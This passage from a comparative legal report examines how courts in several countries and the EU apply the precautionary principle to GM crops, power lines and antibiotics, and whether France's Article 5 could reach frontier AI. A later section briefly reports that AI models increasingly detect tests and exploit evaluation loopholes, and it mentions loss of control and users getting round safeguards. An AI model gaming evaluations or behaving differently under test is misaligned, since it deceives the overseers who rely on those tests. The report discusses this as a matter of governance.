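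On 17 April 2024 the Philippine Court of Appeals revoked the permits for golden rice and Bt eggplant because there was no "full scientific certainty" about their impact, the journalist Bautista reported. The order lasts until the developers resolve all safety, health and legal issues, according to the Philippine News Agency's *CA issues Writ of Kalikasan vs. Golden Rice, Bt Eggplant*. In August 2024 the court clarified that its ban covered only those two crops.

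This test is much harder to meet than the French one, which requires specific evidence of a risk before precaution can justify a refusal. The Philippine court instead counted doubt against the rice, and no food can meet a standard of full certainty. Food regulators in Australia and New Zealand, Canada and the United States had reviewed golden rice in 2017 and 2018 without finding a safety problem. Opponents also doubted that it would work, citing an Indian study which found that its beta-carotene degrades quickly in storage. That finding is a good reason to test the rice's benefit, but it does little to show that the rice is dangerous.

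PhilRice asked the Supreme Court to overturn the ruling. The court was still reviewing it in December 2025, according to a US Department of Agriculture report cited by the Manila Bulletin (2025).

The Philippines still allows some GM crops. Filipino farmers have grown insect-resistant GM maize since 2002, and in April 2026 officials approved a GM rice high in iron and zinc for commercial propagation, according to ISAAA's *The Future of Food and Law II* (2026). ISAAA promotes biotech crops and was a party to the 2015 case. It and an industry association now hold seminars for Philippine judges. At a 2025 workshop ISAAA ran with Bayer, participants called for a "calibrated, risk-based" use of precaution.

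### India: a tie that keeps mustard out

India's Supreme Court made the precautionary principle part of national law in 1996, in a case about polluting tanneries. It drew on the constitutional right to life and on duties to protect the environment, and it put the burden on developers to show that their activities are environmentally harmless. Campaigners first brought GM crops before the court in the mid-2000s.

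The main dispute now is over a GM mustard that the Genetic Engineering Appraisal Committee, a government expert body, cleared for commercial release in October 2022. Opponents argued that it could contaminate ordinary mustard. In early November, with ten to fifteen days of ideal planting time left, the court told the government to prevent planting until the next hearing (Mishra, Kumar and Mukherjee, *SC orders status quo on sowing of GM mustard*). The government then promised orally to take no further steps until judgment.

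The Supreme Court of India (2024) delivered that judgment on 23 July 2024, and its two judges disagreed. Justice Nagarathna quashed the approval because the committee had not relied on any Indian studies of the crop's environmental effects, the legal news service Manupatra reports. Justice Karol upheld it because a properly constituted expert body had made the decision, and he found no "manifest arbitrariness", a standard close to manifest error in France. Both judges reviewed the same file under the same constitution, and their conclusions depended on how far each was willing to defer to the committee.

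They did agree that courts may review GMO decisions. They also ordered the government to write a national policy on GM crops after consulting the states, farmers and agricultural experts. The policy was due within four months, according to Bar and Bench.

After the split verdict, the government's oral promise still prevented a release of GM mustard, ThePrint explained, and the case went to a larger bench. DY365's *Supreme Court Sets April Hearing for Petitions Challenging GM Mustard Approval* (2025) reported that three judges would hear it on 15 and 16 April 2025. In February 2026 a panel of ministers began its own review, focusing on field trials. ChinaTechNews' *India a complex market for GM crops with Govt indecisive, say analysts* (2026) still described the government as undecided that December, with insect-resistant cotton the only GM crop approved for cultivation.

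Politics may keep GM food crops out of India whatever the judges decide. In November 2026 the trade minister, Piyush Goyal, said India would never allow GM imports, according to Business Standard's *India will never allow imports of genetically modified products* (2026), though India already allows imports of oil from GM soya and canola.

Meanwhile, farmers have planted herbicide-tolerant cotton without approval. Sales of the unapproved seed rose from 3.5 million packets in 2017 to 7.5 million in 2020–21, according to a think tank that ChinaTechNews cites. Hindustan Times' *Why unapproved HTBt cotton production is spreading across India* (2026) points to demand for a crop that lowers the cost of weeding. This is a poor outcome for anyone who takes precaution seriously, because the crop is spreading and nobody is responsible for monitoring it.

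### Brazil: judges leave the limits alone

Article 225 of Brazil's constitution guarantees an ecologically balanced environment and requires impact studies for potentially damaging works. Brazilian courts derive the precautionary principle from it, although it does not name the principle. Residents' associations in São Paulo feared that magnetic fields from power lines could cause cancer, and they relied on precaution to sue the electricity company Eletropaulo. The state court ordered the company to reduce the field to 1 microtesla, a limit the court took from Swiss law.

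In June 2016 the Supreme Federal Court reversed that order by a majority. It held that courts may review how public authorities apply precaution, but should check only whether they have stayed within the formal limits of the concept, and otherwise respect the choices of the legislature and the administration. A 2009 statute had adopted the exposure limits recommended by the World Health Organization. Given the uncertain science, the court saw no obstacle "for now" to keeping them.

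The Brazilian court had broadly the same evidence as the French judges in Stop THT, but it found compliance with the national limits sufficient. The French judges also examined what the company had done for people living near the line. The Brazilian approach is a weaker form of precaution, because a company could comply with the limits without considering the homes beside its line.

Brazil had earlier tried stricter judicial control over herbicide-tolerant soya. From 1998 federal courts blocked its commercial release because the government had not required an environmental impact study. Farmers in the south planted seed smuggled from Argentina, and in 2003 the government began legalising crops already in the ground. A 2005 law gave safety decisions to a technical commission, CTNBio, and the Supreme Federal Court upheld that arrangement in 2023. Brazil now grows more GM crops than any country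 except the United States. The courts' demand for a study was reasonable, but the block failed because the state could not enforce it.

### Switzerland: a ban with research and an end date

On 27 November 2005 Swiss voters approved a popular initiative that barred farmers from using GM plants and animals for five years. The vote was 55.7 per cent in favour, with a majority in every canton. The ban went into the constitution as a transitional provision, and it did not cover research.

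The government then commissioned a national research programme, NRP 59, on the benefits and risks of releasing GM plants. Its budget of 12 million francs funded about thirty projects, from soil ecology to consumer behaviour. Its final report in August 2012 found no evidence that the GM plants already in commercial use harmed health or the environment. The programme concluded that Swiss farmers could grow GM and conventional crops side by side at modest cost, but expected little economic gain from the GM varieties then available.

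The field trials produced knowledge that laboratory work could not have. Researchers from Zurich grew wheat they had engineered to resist mildew. It did well in the greenhouse, but in the field some lines lost up to 56 per cent of their yield and became much more susceptible to ergot, a toxic fungus. This is a strong argument for allowing trials during a ban, because the trials revealed the problem in small plots before any farmer had the seed.

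The trials were expensive to protect. Activists damaged the wheat plots near Zurich in 2008. Thomas Bernauer and colleagues later calculated that for every franc spent on research, another 78 centimes went to security. In 2014 the federal research institute Agroscope opened a guarded site for GM trials, which France did not have. Scientists have since tested wheat, potatoes, apples and barley there.

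Parliament had already extended the ban once by statute, partly to wait for the results of NRP 59. A few months after the results were published, it extended the ban again, and it has done so three more times since, most recently in 2025, until the end of 2030. Supporters increasingly defended the ban by arguing that consumers did not want GM food and that a GM-free label helped Swiss farmers. Those are legitimate aims of farm policy, but they have little to do with uncertain environmental harm.

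The moratorium became harder to defend as a safety measure after 2012, and its continuation looks like paralysis under this report's definition. But the constitutional ban isn't solely responsible, because it expired in 2010 and Parliament chose every extension. Because the moratorium had end dates, legislators had to vote again and give reasons. In the 2021 extension, they required the government to propose separate rules for gene-edited plants that contain no foreign genes, and the government put a draft law out to consultation in 2025. The French ban on GM maize has no end date that would prompt such a debate.

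### Mexico and Ecuador: bans without an end date

Maize originated in Mexico, where many farmers still plant local varieties that GM pollen could reach. In September 2013 a federal judge hearing a class action suspended permits for GM maize while the case continued. The Supreme Court upheld that interim order in 2021. The order eventually allowed some contained experiments under judicial supervision, but it blocked commercial planting without a final ruling on the risks.

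Mexico added the ban to its constitution in March 2025. Article 4 now requires maize cultivation in the country to be free of genetic modifications made with techniques that overcome natural barriers to reproduction or recombination, such as transgenic methods. The provision has no end date and no exception for field trials, though it requires the state to promote scientific research. The wording may allow gene editing that adds no foreign DNA. GM maize can still be put to other uses after an official evaluation, so Mexico can keep importing American grain for animal feed.

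Mexico drew that distinction after losing a trade dispute. In December 2024 a panel under the trade agreement between Mexico, the United States and Canada ruled against Mexican restrictions on GM maize in tortillas and their gradual extension to other uses. It found that Mexico had not based them on a proper risk assessment. The panel did not consider the cultivation ban, which Mexico's trading partners had not challenged. Mexico then dropped the import restrictions and wrote the cultivation ban into its constitution. This protected the ban more from a later Mexican government than from the trade panel.

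Ecuador declared itself free of GM crops and seeds in Article 401 of its 2008 constitution. For an exception, the president must justify a national interest and the National Assembly must approve it. In 2017 the Assembly passed a seed law that allowed GM seed into the country for scientific research, but the Constitutional Court struck that provision down in January 2022.

Ecuador's Article 401 treats a research plot much like a commercial crop, so scientists need political approval before they can gather the evidence that might justify an exception. Switzerland also banned cultivation, but its researchers needed only the ordinary permits for field trials, and only Switzerland produced new evidence on a substantial scale.

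### What the blocked cases had in common

| Court case | Who carried the burden | How judges treated the experts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ecuador, Los Cedros | those proposing the mine | found no adequate study to defer to | mining barred in the forest |
| Philippines, golden rice and Bt eggplant | developers and the agencies that approved them | did not accept regulators' safety findings | permits revoked in 2024; appeal pending in December 2025 |
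| India, GM mustard | the developer, under a 1996 precedent | one judge deferred to them, the other did not | no release since the 2022 approval |
| Brazil, power lines | in practice, residents who wanted stricter limits | accepted the existing limits | lines unchanged |

The burden of proof distinguishes these cases better than constitutional wording does. The Philippines has no constitutional precautionary clause, yet its judges demanded more certainty than the French constitution has ever required. Brazilian judges started from a similarly general environmental right and left the technology in place. Explicit wording mattered in Ecuador, where the court relied on Article 73's command to restrict dangerous activities.

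Shifting the burden of proof to a technology's proponent doesn't have to block the technology, as long as evidence can meet the standard. For example, a judge could require a company to produce a competent study of a named risk, and allow the project if the study finds nothing serious. The Philippine ruling required full certainty, and the Ecuadorian court doubted that adequate studies were possible. Under either approach, more research may not change the result.

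An expert body was not enough to keep a technology from being blocked. India and the Philippines both had one, and judges overrode it or disagreed about whether to trust it. The judges mostly objected to flaws in the process that a government can fix, such as missing local studies or weak public participation. The Philippines fixed them with new rules in 2016, but the next court still refused to accept the result.

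Delay also accounted for much of the effect. An interim order and an oral promise have kept GM mustard out of Indian fields, and Mexico's interim order lasted more than a decade, with no expiry date in either case. Setting a deadline for each interim order, with a duty to justify any extension, would address this more directly than changing the precautionary principle itself. Swiss experience suggests that a deadline would at least force a new decision, though not necessarily a different one.

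These comparisons cannot show that any one feature caused a technology to stall. They cover six countries, mostly concern GM crops, and draw on cases that are well known partly because something dramatic happened. Public hostility to GM food may have produced both the litigation and the demanding judges. Brazil's power lines already carried electricity to millions of people, so a court ruling against them risked more immediate harm than one ruling against a crop that had not been planted.

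The Philippines is a slightly better comparison, because its GM maize and golden rice fall under the same constitution. Farmers were already growing the maize before the Supreme Court wrote its precautionary rules in 2010, while golden rice reached the courts afterwards. That timing fits the idea that the rules mattered. But another rice, rich in iron and zinc, received its commercial permit in 2026 under the same rules, and it will be a proper test of them only if someone takes it to court.

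## How does the European Union's treaty principle work, and does its AI law follow it?

The European Union entrenched the precautionary principle through the Maastricht Treaty, which took effect in 1993, more than a decade before France entrenched it. The principle is now in Article 191(2) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which bases EU environmental policy on precaution, prevention, repair of damage at its source and the rule that the polluter pays. The treaty defines none of these. The European Commission and the EU courts worked out what precaution means, mostly in disputes over farm products. The principle had a fairly settled legal meaning by the time the EU adopted its AI Act in 2024, but the Act mostly takes a different approach.

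### The Commission's guidelines

In April 1999 the member states' ministers asked the European Commission for guidelines, and it replied with the *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000). The Communication sets three conditions that must be met before anyone invokes the principle. Someone must have identified a potentially dangerous effect, experts must have evaluated the evidence as fully as they can, and they must still be unable to determine the risk with enough certainty.

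The treaty mentions precaution only for the environment, but the Commission also applies it to human, animal and plant health. The damage need not be both serious and irreversible, as it must be under the French clause. The authority asks whether the possible effects are compatible with the level of protection the EU has chosen, and the Commission calls that choice "an eminently political responsibility". An authority may decide to do nothing, fund research, issue a recommendation or ban a product. Any measure it takes must:

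- be proportionate to the chosen level of protection
- treat comparable situations alike and fit with measures in similar fields
- follow an examination of the costs and benefits of acting and of not acting
- stay open to review as the science develops
- be capable of making someone responsible for producing the missing evidence.

Unlike Article 5, the guidelines mention cost. As in France, a provisional measure need not have an end date. The burden of proof varies by product. Makers of medicines, pesticides and food additives must show that their products are safe before selling them. For most other products, according to EUR-Lex's *The precautionary principle*, consumers must prove the danger, though an authority taking precautionary action can shift that burden to the producer case by case.

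The guidelines cannot change the treaty, but the EU courts hold the institutions to their published guidelines, so a company can challenge a ban that departs from them.

### Pfizer and the antibiotic in animal feed

The leading case concerned virginiamycin, an antibiotic that farmers mixed into feed in low doses to make animals grow faster. It belongs to the streptogramins, a class of drugs that doctors use against some human infections. Denmark banned it in feed after its veterinary laboratory warned that bacteria in animals could become resistant to it and pass that resistance to people. The laboratory acknowledged that Danish doctors did not yet use streptogramins, so there was no acute threat.

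The EU's scientific committee on animal nutrition concluded in July 1998 that the Danish data did not justify the ban. Days later Denmark submitted results from an experiment on live rats that gave new evidence of transfer, but the committee said they added nothing new. In December the Council, which represents the member states' governments, nevertheless banned virginiamycin and three other antibiotics in feed throughout the EU. In the regulation, the Council called the ban an interim measure that lawmakers could reconsider after further investigation.

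Pfizer, the world's only producer of virginiamycin, sued. It accused the institutions of pursuing "zero risk" and acting out of political expediency, according to the court's press release in Times Higher Education's *Applying precautionary principle to veterinary pharmaceuticals, CFI upholds ban on antibiotic additives* (2002). The Court of First Instance, now called the General Court, upheld the ban on 11 September 2002.

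The court agreed with Pfizer that a purely hypothetical risk cannot justify a ban. The scientific data available at the time must adequately support the existence of the risk, but need not prove it. Nobody can show that an additive carries no risk at all, so requiring such proof could justify banning any additive.

The institutions must also obtain a scientific assessment from excellent, independent and transparent experts, as thorough as the circumstances allow. If the data do not permit a full assessment, the institutions may still act. They may reject their experts' advice, but they must give reasons of a scientific level at least equal to that of the advice. The court found that the committee's brief dismissal of the rat evidence was not a scientific opinion, because the committee had not followed its own procedure or given reasons.

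The court then reviewed the decision itself only for manifest error, and found none. Resistance is virtually irreversible, and doctors benefit from having several antibiotics to choose from. The court also accepted that protecting patients with weak immune systems was a legitimate aim. It held that the ban was proportionate and that the Council did not have to wait for more research.

In *The Precautionary Principle*, Segnana (2002) approved of this approach, in which the court is strict about the assessment and lenient about the political choice. French judges later did much the same in the Stop THT case on power lines. But the strictness has limits. In a companion case brought by Alpharma, the court upheld a ban on the antibiotic bacitracin zinc although the committee had given no opinion on it, because evidence about other antibiotics of the same class was enough. That reasoning is sensible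 for chemically related drugs, but its strength depends on how similar the products are.

The interim ban never ended. From 2006 the EU prohibited the remaining antibiotic growth promoters too.

### What the principle requires of lawmakers

In *Blaise* (2019), the EU Court of Justice considered what the precautionary principle requires lawmakers to do, whereas *Pfizer* concerned what it allows authorities to do. Activists in south-western France had damaged cans of glyphosate weedkiller in shops, and the criminal court at Foix asked whether the EU's pesticide regulation breached the principle. The French court's concerns included that the regulation neglected the combined effects of chemicals and let companies supply their own safety studies.

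The Court of Justice held that EU lawmakers must respect the precautionary principle when they write rules on pesticides. But because lawmakers have to balance several objectives, judges check only for manifest error. The court found none and upheld the regulation, but interpreted it strictly, so authorities may not automatically give the applicant's studies the most weight. The Paris appeal court's 2025 order on pesticide assessments draws on that interpretation. In 2021 the Court of Justice rejected Bayer's appeal over restrictions on neonicotinoids, holding that authorities need not complete an exhaustive risk assessment before taking precautionary measures.

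Leonelli's *Judicial Review of Compliance with the Precautionary Principle from Paraquat to Blaise* describes precaution as an inner limit on the institutions' broad discretion. The limit is loose because the principle gives EU lawmakers wide freedom to restrict products with uncertain risks but rarely requires them to. It has more effect on how judges interpret existing laws, as when the Court of Justice ruled in 2018 that the GMO rules cover gene-edited crops.

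### What the AI Act regulates

The AI Act imposes different duties according to what an AI system is used for and, for general-purpose models, how capable they are.

| Part of the Act | What it requires | Applies from | Main concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bans | nobody may sell or use AI for listed purposes, such as social scoring | February 2025 | known threats to rights |
| High-risk systems | providers must manage risks, check data quality, keep records and allow human oversight | December 2027 or August 2028 | mostly known threats to rights and safety |
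| General-purpose models with systemic risk | providers must evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and secure it | August 2025 | largely uncertain harms |

The bans mostly cover practices that lawmakers considered wrong even when the technology works as intended. A government that scores citizens on their social behaviour violates their rights regardless of what scientists learn about it. Lawmakers also had scientific doubts about inferring emotions at work and in schools, which partly explain that ban. But they doubted whether the technology works, whereas precaution deals with uncertainty about harm.

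High-risk systems include those that screen job applicants, assess creditworthiness or help police and border officials, as well as safety components in products such as medical devices. People already understand how these systems cause harm, for example by learning discrimination from past hiring decisions, but are uncertain whether a particular system will do so. In French terms, the duties on high-risk systems are closer to prevention than to precaution.

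The duties for general-purpose models come closest to precaution because they apply without anyone having to show that a model is dangerous. They cover models whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced ones, and whose effects on public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society could spread widely. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations.

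### Constitutional values or precaution under another name?

Vargas and De Gregorio (2026) argue in *The Transformation of European Risk Regulation* that EU digital law has moved away from the precautionary tradition. They compare the AI Act, the data protection regulation and the Digital Services Act, which governs online platforms, with older laws on food, medicines and pollution. Under the older laws, public agencies assess physical hazards that scientists can measure, and authorities set limits or refuse approval. Under digital law, companies assess the risks they themselves pose to fundamental rights and democracy, which have no standard unit of measurement. Regulators respond mainly with audits, reports and corrections rather than bans.

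Vargas and De Gregorio explain this as a response to private power. Technology companies hold the data and understand the systems, so regulators depend on them for information. Constitutional principles such as proportionality and accountability give public authorities a basis for intervening anyway. Vargas and De Gregorio acknowledge that people's rights may suffer serious interference before any enforcement takes effect.

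The opposing view is that the AI Act is precautionary. Its duties apply before harm occurs, and providers must show that high-risk systems comply before selling them, much as pesticide makers must for their products. Vargas and De Gregorio themselves concede that the bans and the threshold for general-purpose models contain precautionary elements. Some critics linked AI rules with precaution before the Act existed. In 2019, Daniel Castro and Michael McLaughlin of the American think tank ITIF argued that the precautionary principle undermines progress in AI.

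Amodio argues in *A Post-Normal Science Framework for Rethinking EU AI Governance* that the AI Act falls short of precaution. Environmental law treats uncertainty as a permanent feature of complex systems and as a reason to act. The Act recognises that AI is unpredictable but relies on risk categories, conformity checks and technical standards that assume people can know and control the risks. Amodio also warns that companies may write their own priorities into those standards.

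Vargas and De Gregorio describe the high-risk duties well, but their thesis fits the most capable models less well. The gravest risks from those models include biological weapons and attacks on infrastructure. These are physical harms that developers test for empirically, so the subject is closer to Pfizer's antibiotic than to data protection. Vargas and De Gregorio's point about who makes the assessment still applies fully to these models.

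### The Code of Practice

The strongest evidence for the precautionary reading of the Act comes from the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), a voluntary set of commitments that independent experts drafted to help companies comply with the Act. In a recital to its safety and security chapter, signatories recognise the "important role" of the precautionary principle, particularly where missing or poor data prevent a complete assessment of a systemic risk. The only consequence stated in the recital is that companies should consider trends in adoption and research when they identify risks.

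The commitments themselves are more demanding:

- Signatories must always examine four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.
- For each of the four they define measurable levels of risk, including at least one that the model has not reached, and estimate when a future model will exceed the highest level their models have reached so far.
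- They add a safety margin for what they may have missed, such as tests that fail to bring out a model's full abilities or safeguards that users get around.
- They continue developing, selling or using a model only if they find its risks acceptable. Otherwise they must hold it back, restrict it or withdraw it as necessary, add safeguards and assess it again.
- They report to the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, before release, and review their safety framework at least every twelve months.

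This is close to the procedure of assessment, protective measures and review in the Commission's 2000 guidelines, with the producer supplying the evidence. Using trends to identify future risks can be consistent with Pfizer's rule against conjecture. The court in Alpharma let authorities reason from known antibiotics to a related one, and a forecast based on measured progress in earlier models is a similar inference. The inference becomes weaker as the forecast reaches further ahead.

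In the older tradition of the guidelines and the Pfizer judgment, public authorities decide what risk is acceptable because they answer to voters. Under the Code, each company instead writes its own acceptance criteria and justifies them to the AI Office, which therefore needs enough experts to challenge them. The drafting chairs recommended expanding the office's AI safety unit to 100 staff, in a statement included in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*.

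The same chairs assumed that the systemic-risk duties would cover only about 5 to 15 companies. They warned that hundreds of models could cross the computing threshold within a few years, and urged the Commission to update it. An easily measured threshold is useful when nobody can measure danger directly, but without revision it will also catch models that are no longer among the most capable.

The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta, which announced in July 2025 that it would not sign, is absent, as are major Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba. Non-signatories must still obey the Act and show compliance in other ways. Several signatories are small companies that the safety chapter probably does not affect,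 so the total overstates the chapter's reach. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, regards the chapter as the clearest account so far of how the EU expects frontier developers to test and secure their models.

### The Digital Omnibus

The first high-risk duties were due to apply on 2 August 2026, but an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus took effect six days earlier and postponed them, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Providers of systems for uses such as hiring and policing now have until 2 December 2027, and makers of products with AI safety components until 2 August 2028. The main official reason was a delay in the technical standards that companies need to show compliance. Amodio had argued that the decisive choices about the Act would be made when those standards were written, and the postponement supports that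 argument.

The amendment also banned, from 2 December 2026, AI tools that create child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. Lawmakers could therefore act quickly against a harm with visible victims while delaying broader safeguards. They left the duties for the most capable models in force.

Article 191(2) did not prevent the EU from postponing the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, but this is a weak test of treaty-level precaution. Those duties mainly protect people's rights against known threats, while the courts have mostly applied the precautionary principle to the environment and health. Even if the principle did apply, judges would look only for manifest error, and they would probably accept the lack of standards as a sufficient reason for the delay.

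It would also be hard to bring a case. Pfizer could sue directly because it was the only producer of virginiamycin and had an application for a new authorisation pending. A job applicant whom an unchecked hiring system may reject has no comparable standing and would have to persuade a national court to refer the question, as the defendants at Foix did. Companies that object to a precaution can therefore reach the EU courts more easily than the people it is meant to protect.

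Postponing the duties on the most capable models would be a better test of the principle, because those duties address health and safety risks that nobody can yet measure. After *Blaise*, lawmakers would need a defensible reason for the delay, but the court would probably not require much more.

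## Would Article 5 reach frontier AI as it is written?

Article 5 would cover only a small part of the risk from frontier AI, because it protects the environment and most of the harms people fear from AI would fall directly on human beings. French law has largely settled what each element of the clause means for crops, phone masts, power lines and pesticides. None of the rulings that shaped the clause concerned AI, so any claim about how it applies to AI models is an inference.

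| Element of Article 5 | Settled in French law | Inference for frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertain damage | specific evidence must make the risk credible; ignorance is not enough | help with biological weapons probably qualifies; loss of control is doubtful |
| To the environment | a threat to health alone does not count, but environmental harm that could seriously damage health does | most AI harms fall outside |
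| Serious and irreversible | damage to the environment must be both; harm that reaches health through the environment need only be serious | a released pathogen could meet either threshold |
| Public authorities, within their remits | the clause creates no new powers and reaches companies only through official decisions | no French authority licenses models, so few decisions exist to review |
| Assessment and provisional, proportionate measures | authorities answer for their efforts, not the result | an assessment with some safeguards would probably be enough; the clause would not require a ban |

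DREAL Auvergne-Rhône-Alpes calls Article 5 an autonomous, precise and unconditional rule, so a claimant could rely on it in an AI case even if Parliament had passed no law on AI.

### Is there damage to the environment?

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the science for governments by more than 100 independent experts, covers eight emerging risks: crime using AI-generated content, manipulation, cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, unreliable systems, loss of control, disruption of labour markets and threats to human autonomy. Fraud, manipulation and lost jobs are not environmental damage on any ordinary reading. A cyberattack might be, if it hit a chemical plant or a dam. The other candidates are biological and chemical weapons and, less obviously, loss of control. AI also has a physical footprint, which is not among the eight risks.

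A data centre's footprint is the easiest case to classify, because engineers can estimate its electricity and water use before anyone builds it. Like nitrate pollution, it is mostly a known harm with a known mechanism, so it falls under the duty of prevention in Article 3. The Council of State's *Le juge administratif et le droit de l'environnement* (2015), a guide to its case law, treats prevention and precaution under separate headings. This classification does little to weaken opponents' position, since Article 3 binds the company itself and does not depend on scientific doubt. Article 5 might still apply to part of a project, for example if hydrologists had specific evidence, short of proof, that pumping would permanently damage a wetland. But that dispute would be about water, and the outcome would be the same for a bottling plant.

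The second case is a model that helps someone without expert training make and release a pathogen. If the pathogen attacked crops or wild animals, the damage would plainly be environmental. A human disease is harder to bring under Article 5. In Stop THT, the 2013 power-line case, the Council of State accepted that the article covers environmental harm that could seriously damage health, and a disease that people catch from water or animals seems to qualify. A disease that spreads from person to person may not. Kosciusko-Morizet put hospital infections outside the clause, and Gest and Tourtelier classed the 2009 influenza campaign as prevention rather than precaution.

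The damage would also depend on a third party's crime. A power line produces its magnetic field simply by operating, whereas a model does nothing to the environment until someone acts on its advice. Article 5 does not restrict the cause of the damage, so a deliberate release could count. But none of the leading French disputes centred on deliberate misuse by a third party, and a court might well leave the matter to criminal law and national security.

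Loss of control is the hardest AI risk to bring within Article 5. The experts define it as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining control. That loss is irreversible, but Article 5 covers only irreversible damage to the environment. A claimant's best argument comes from the Charter's preamble, which Gélard reprints in full. It states that the future and very existence of humanity are inseparable from its natural environment, and the Constitutional Council held in May 2014 that the preamble has constitutional value.

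According to the preamble, humanity depends on nature, but that does not make every harm to humanity a harm to nature. An event that killed millions of people but left rivers and forests intact would be hard to describe as damage to the environment.

The claimant would need a scenario in which the system also severely damaged the environment. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) retells one, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's thought experiment about an AI that is told to make paper clips and converts everything within reach, including people, into paper clips or the machines that make them. That would be environmental damage on the largest possible scale, but the courts want evidence, which a thought experiment doesn't provide.

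### Would the evidence count?

In the power-line case, the Council of State accepted a repeated correlation with leukaemia as sufficient, without proof of a cause. In its 2012 ruling on a phone mast, it held that uncertainty did not justify refusing the mast, even though neighbouring countries had taken precautions.

The evidence on biological weapons lies somewhere between these two cases. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, general-purpose systems can supply details about pathogens and expert-level laboratory instructions. In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make such weapons. It is still hard to judge how much the need for materials holds people back. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) cites an international expert consensus that people need less expertise as AI improves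 at tasks such as pathogen design.

A government lawyer would compare the developers, who took precautions because they could not rule out a danger, with France's neighbours, which had set minimum distances for phone masts. The comparison holds for the safeguards, since a precaution is not evidence of the risk it guards against, but it is weaker for the tests that led developers to add them. Developers know their own models best and have a commercial interest in calling them safe, so a judge should take their doubts seriously. The hypothesis would probably be plausible enough for Article 5 if the file included the test results, but it might not be if the file contained only the expert consensus.

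The evidence on loss of control is thinner. The same experts concluded that current systems lacked the capabilities to pose such risks, and that evidence about future capabilities comes from modelling, laboratory studies and theory. They considered only work published before December 2025, and models have advanced a great deal since. A forecast may still fall under the clause. In 2004 Kosciusko-Morizet counted the greenhouse effect, also a forecast, as a matter for precaution, although climate scientists could already measure the gases.

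AI models now more often distinguish tests from real use and find loopholes in evaluations, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed before release. Reassuring test results are therefore less reliable, but in a French court that unreliability is no substitute for positive evidence of danger.

In May 2026, METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the section on automated AI research in a risk report by Anthropic and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion (METR, 2026). Among other faults, METR thought that a survey of how people used the models provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of its sample size and how its questions were framed. Under French law, a finding like this bears on whether anyone has properly assessed the risk, but it does not show that the risk is real.

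METR has also published an independent assessment of how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research in October 2026. Even if such work showed a sharp acceleration, a court would still have to find that faster progress could lead to loss of control, and that loss of control could damage the environment. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that developers have incentives to keep important information proprietary. A claimant could not use the Charter to obtain that information, because the right to information in Article 7 covers only environmental information that public authorities hold.

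The most concrete evidence concerns cyberattacks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a competition in which an AI agent identified 77 per cent of the security flaws present in real software. Criminal groups and state-associated attackers already use general-purpose AI in their operations, though it remains uncertain whether attackers or defenders will gain more from it. But this evidence is about harm to computer systems, which Article 5 barely covers, and that harm is no longer uncertain in the sense that matters for Article 5.

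### What could anyone challenge?

Opponents cannot challenge a permit for training or releasing a model, because France issues none. They could instead challenge the building permit for a data centre, arguing that its owner would use it to train dangerous models.

The power-line ruling suggests how that would go. Opponents complained that officials had split up the environmental study by leaving out the Flamanville 3 nuclear reactor, although the line was partly meant to prepare the grid for it. The court held that the reactor was a separate programme, so the study of the line did not have to consider the reactor's impact. A data centre and the models inside it are at least as easy to separate, because one building can serve many customers and its owner may not know what they will train there in three years. Judges also assess an approval by what scientists knew when the authority signed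 it, so later tests of a new model would not help opponents.

Claimants would do better to challenge a refusal to regulate. Farming and environmental groups did this over mutagenesis, and in 2020 they won an order for further risk assessment, though not the moratorium they wanted. AI campaigners could likewise ask for an assessment of how much models help people make biological weapons, and leave the question of a ban to ministers. Courts are stricter about whether a risk has been assessed than about which measures were chosen, so claimants have the best chance when they ask for an assessment.

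Even so, the government would have good answers. A minister can act only within the ministry's remit, and the Council of State held in the 2011 mast cases that the precautionary principle does not extend that remit. The EU's AI Act already requires developers of the most capable models to evaluate them and reduce their risks, and the European Commission's AI Office supervises that work. EU lawmakers wrote the Act partly to stop member states from adding their own restrictions. France's bans on GM maize failed because EU law had already settled the matter, and a French safety test for models could fail for the same reason. Ministers could also argue that the EU assessment satisfies Article 5. The Council of State accepted a similar argument on 5G in 2021, when it held that compliance with the existing exposure limits was enough.

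France has more room to act on national security, which the AI Act leaves to the member states. But a government using this power would not need the precautionary clause. France did not need it to require authorisation for 5G equipment because of the risk of espionage.

Timing is a problem too, particularly for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, nobody can recall such a model after its release, and users can remove its safeguards more easily. Article 5 relies on provisional measures that authorities revise as they learn more, but a suspension would achieve little once copies were in circulation. The authority would therefore have to act before release, when it would have the least evidence.

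If Parliament passed a law making it easier to build or release powerful models, its members could also refer the law to the Constitutional Council before promulgation and invoke Article 5, though the Council has never struck down a statute on that ground.

### Does international law already require regulation?

Druzin and colleagues think claimants do not need a new clause. They argue that international law already obliges states to regulate AI because it might cause human extinction.

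Their argument begins with the legal status of precaution, a principle found in many environmental treaties. In 2011 the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea tied it to due diligence, the care that a state must take over activities under its control. A state fails in that duty if it disregards plausible indications of a risk. They then extend the principle beyond the environment, citing treaties on chemicals and biotechnology, the World Trade Organization's rules on food safety, EU case law on medicines, and the Rio Declaration, which places human beings at the centre of its concerns. They also cite the right to life, which requires states to protect people from reasonably foreseeable threats. The European Court of Human Rights has applied that right to a waste site and a reservoir near people's homes. From these sources they derive a duty on states to license and supervise AI development,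 including development by private companies.

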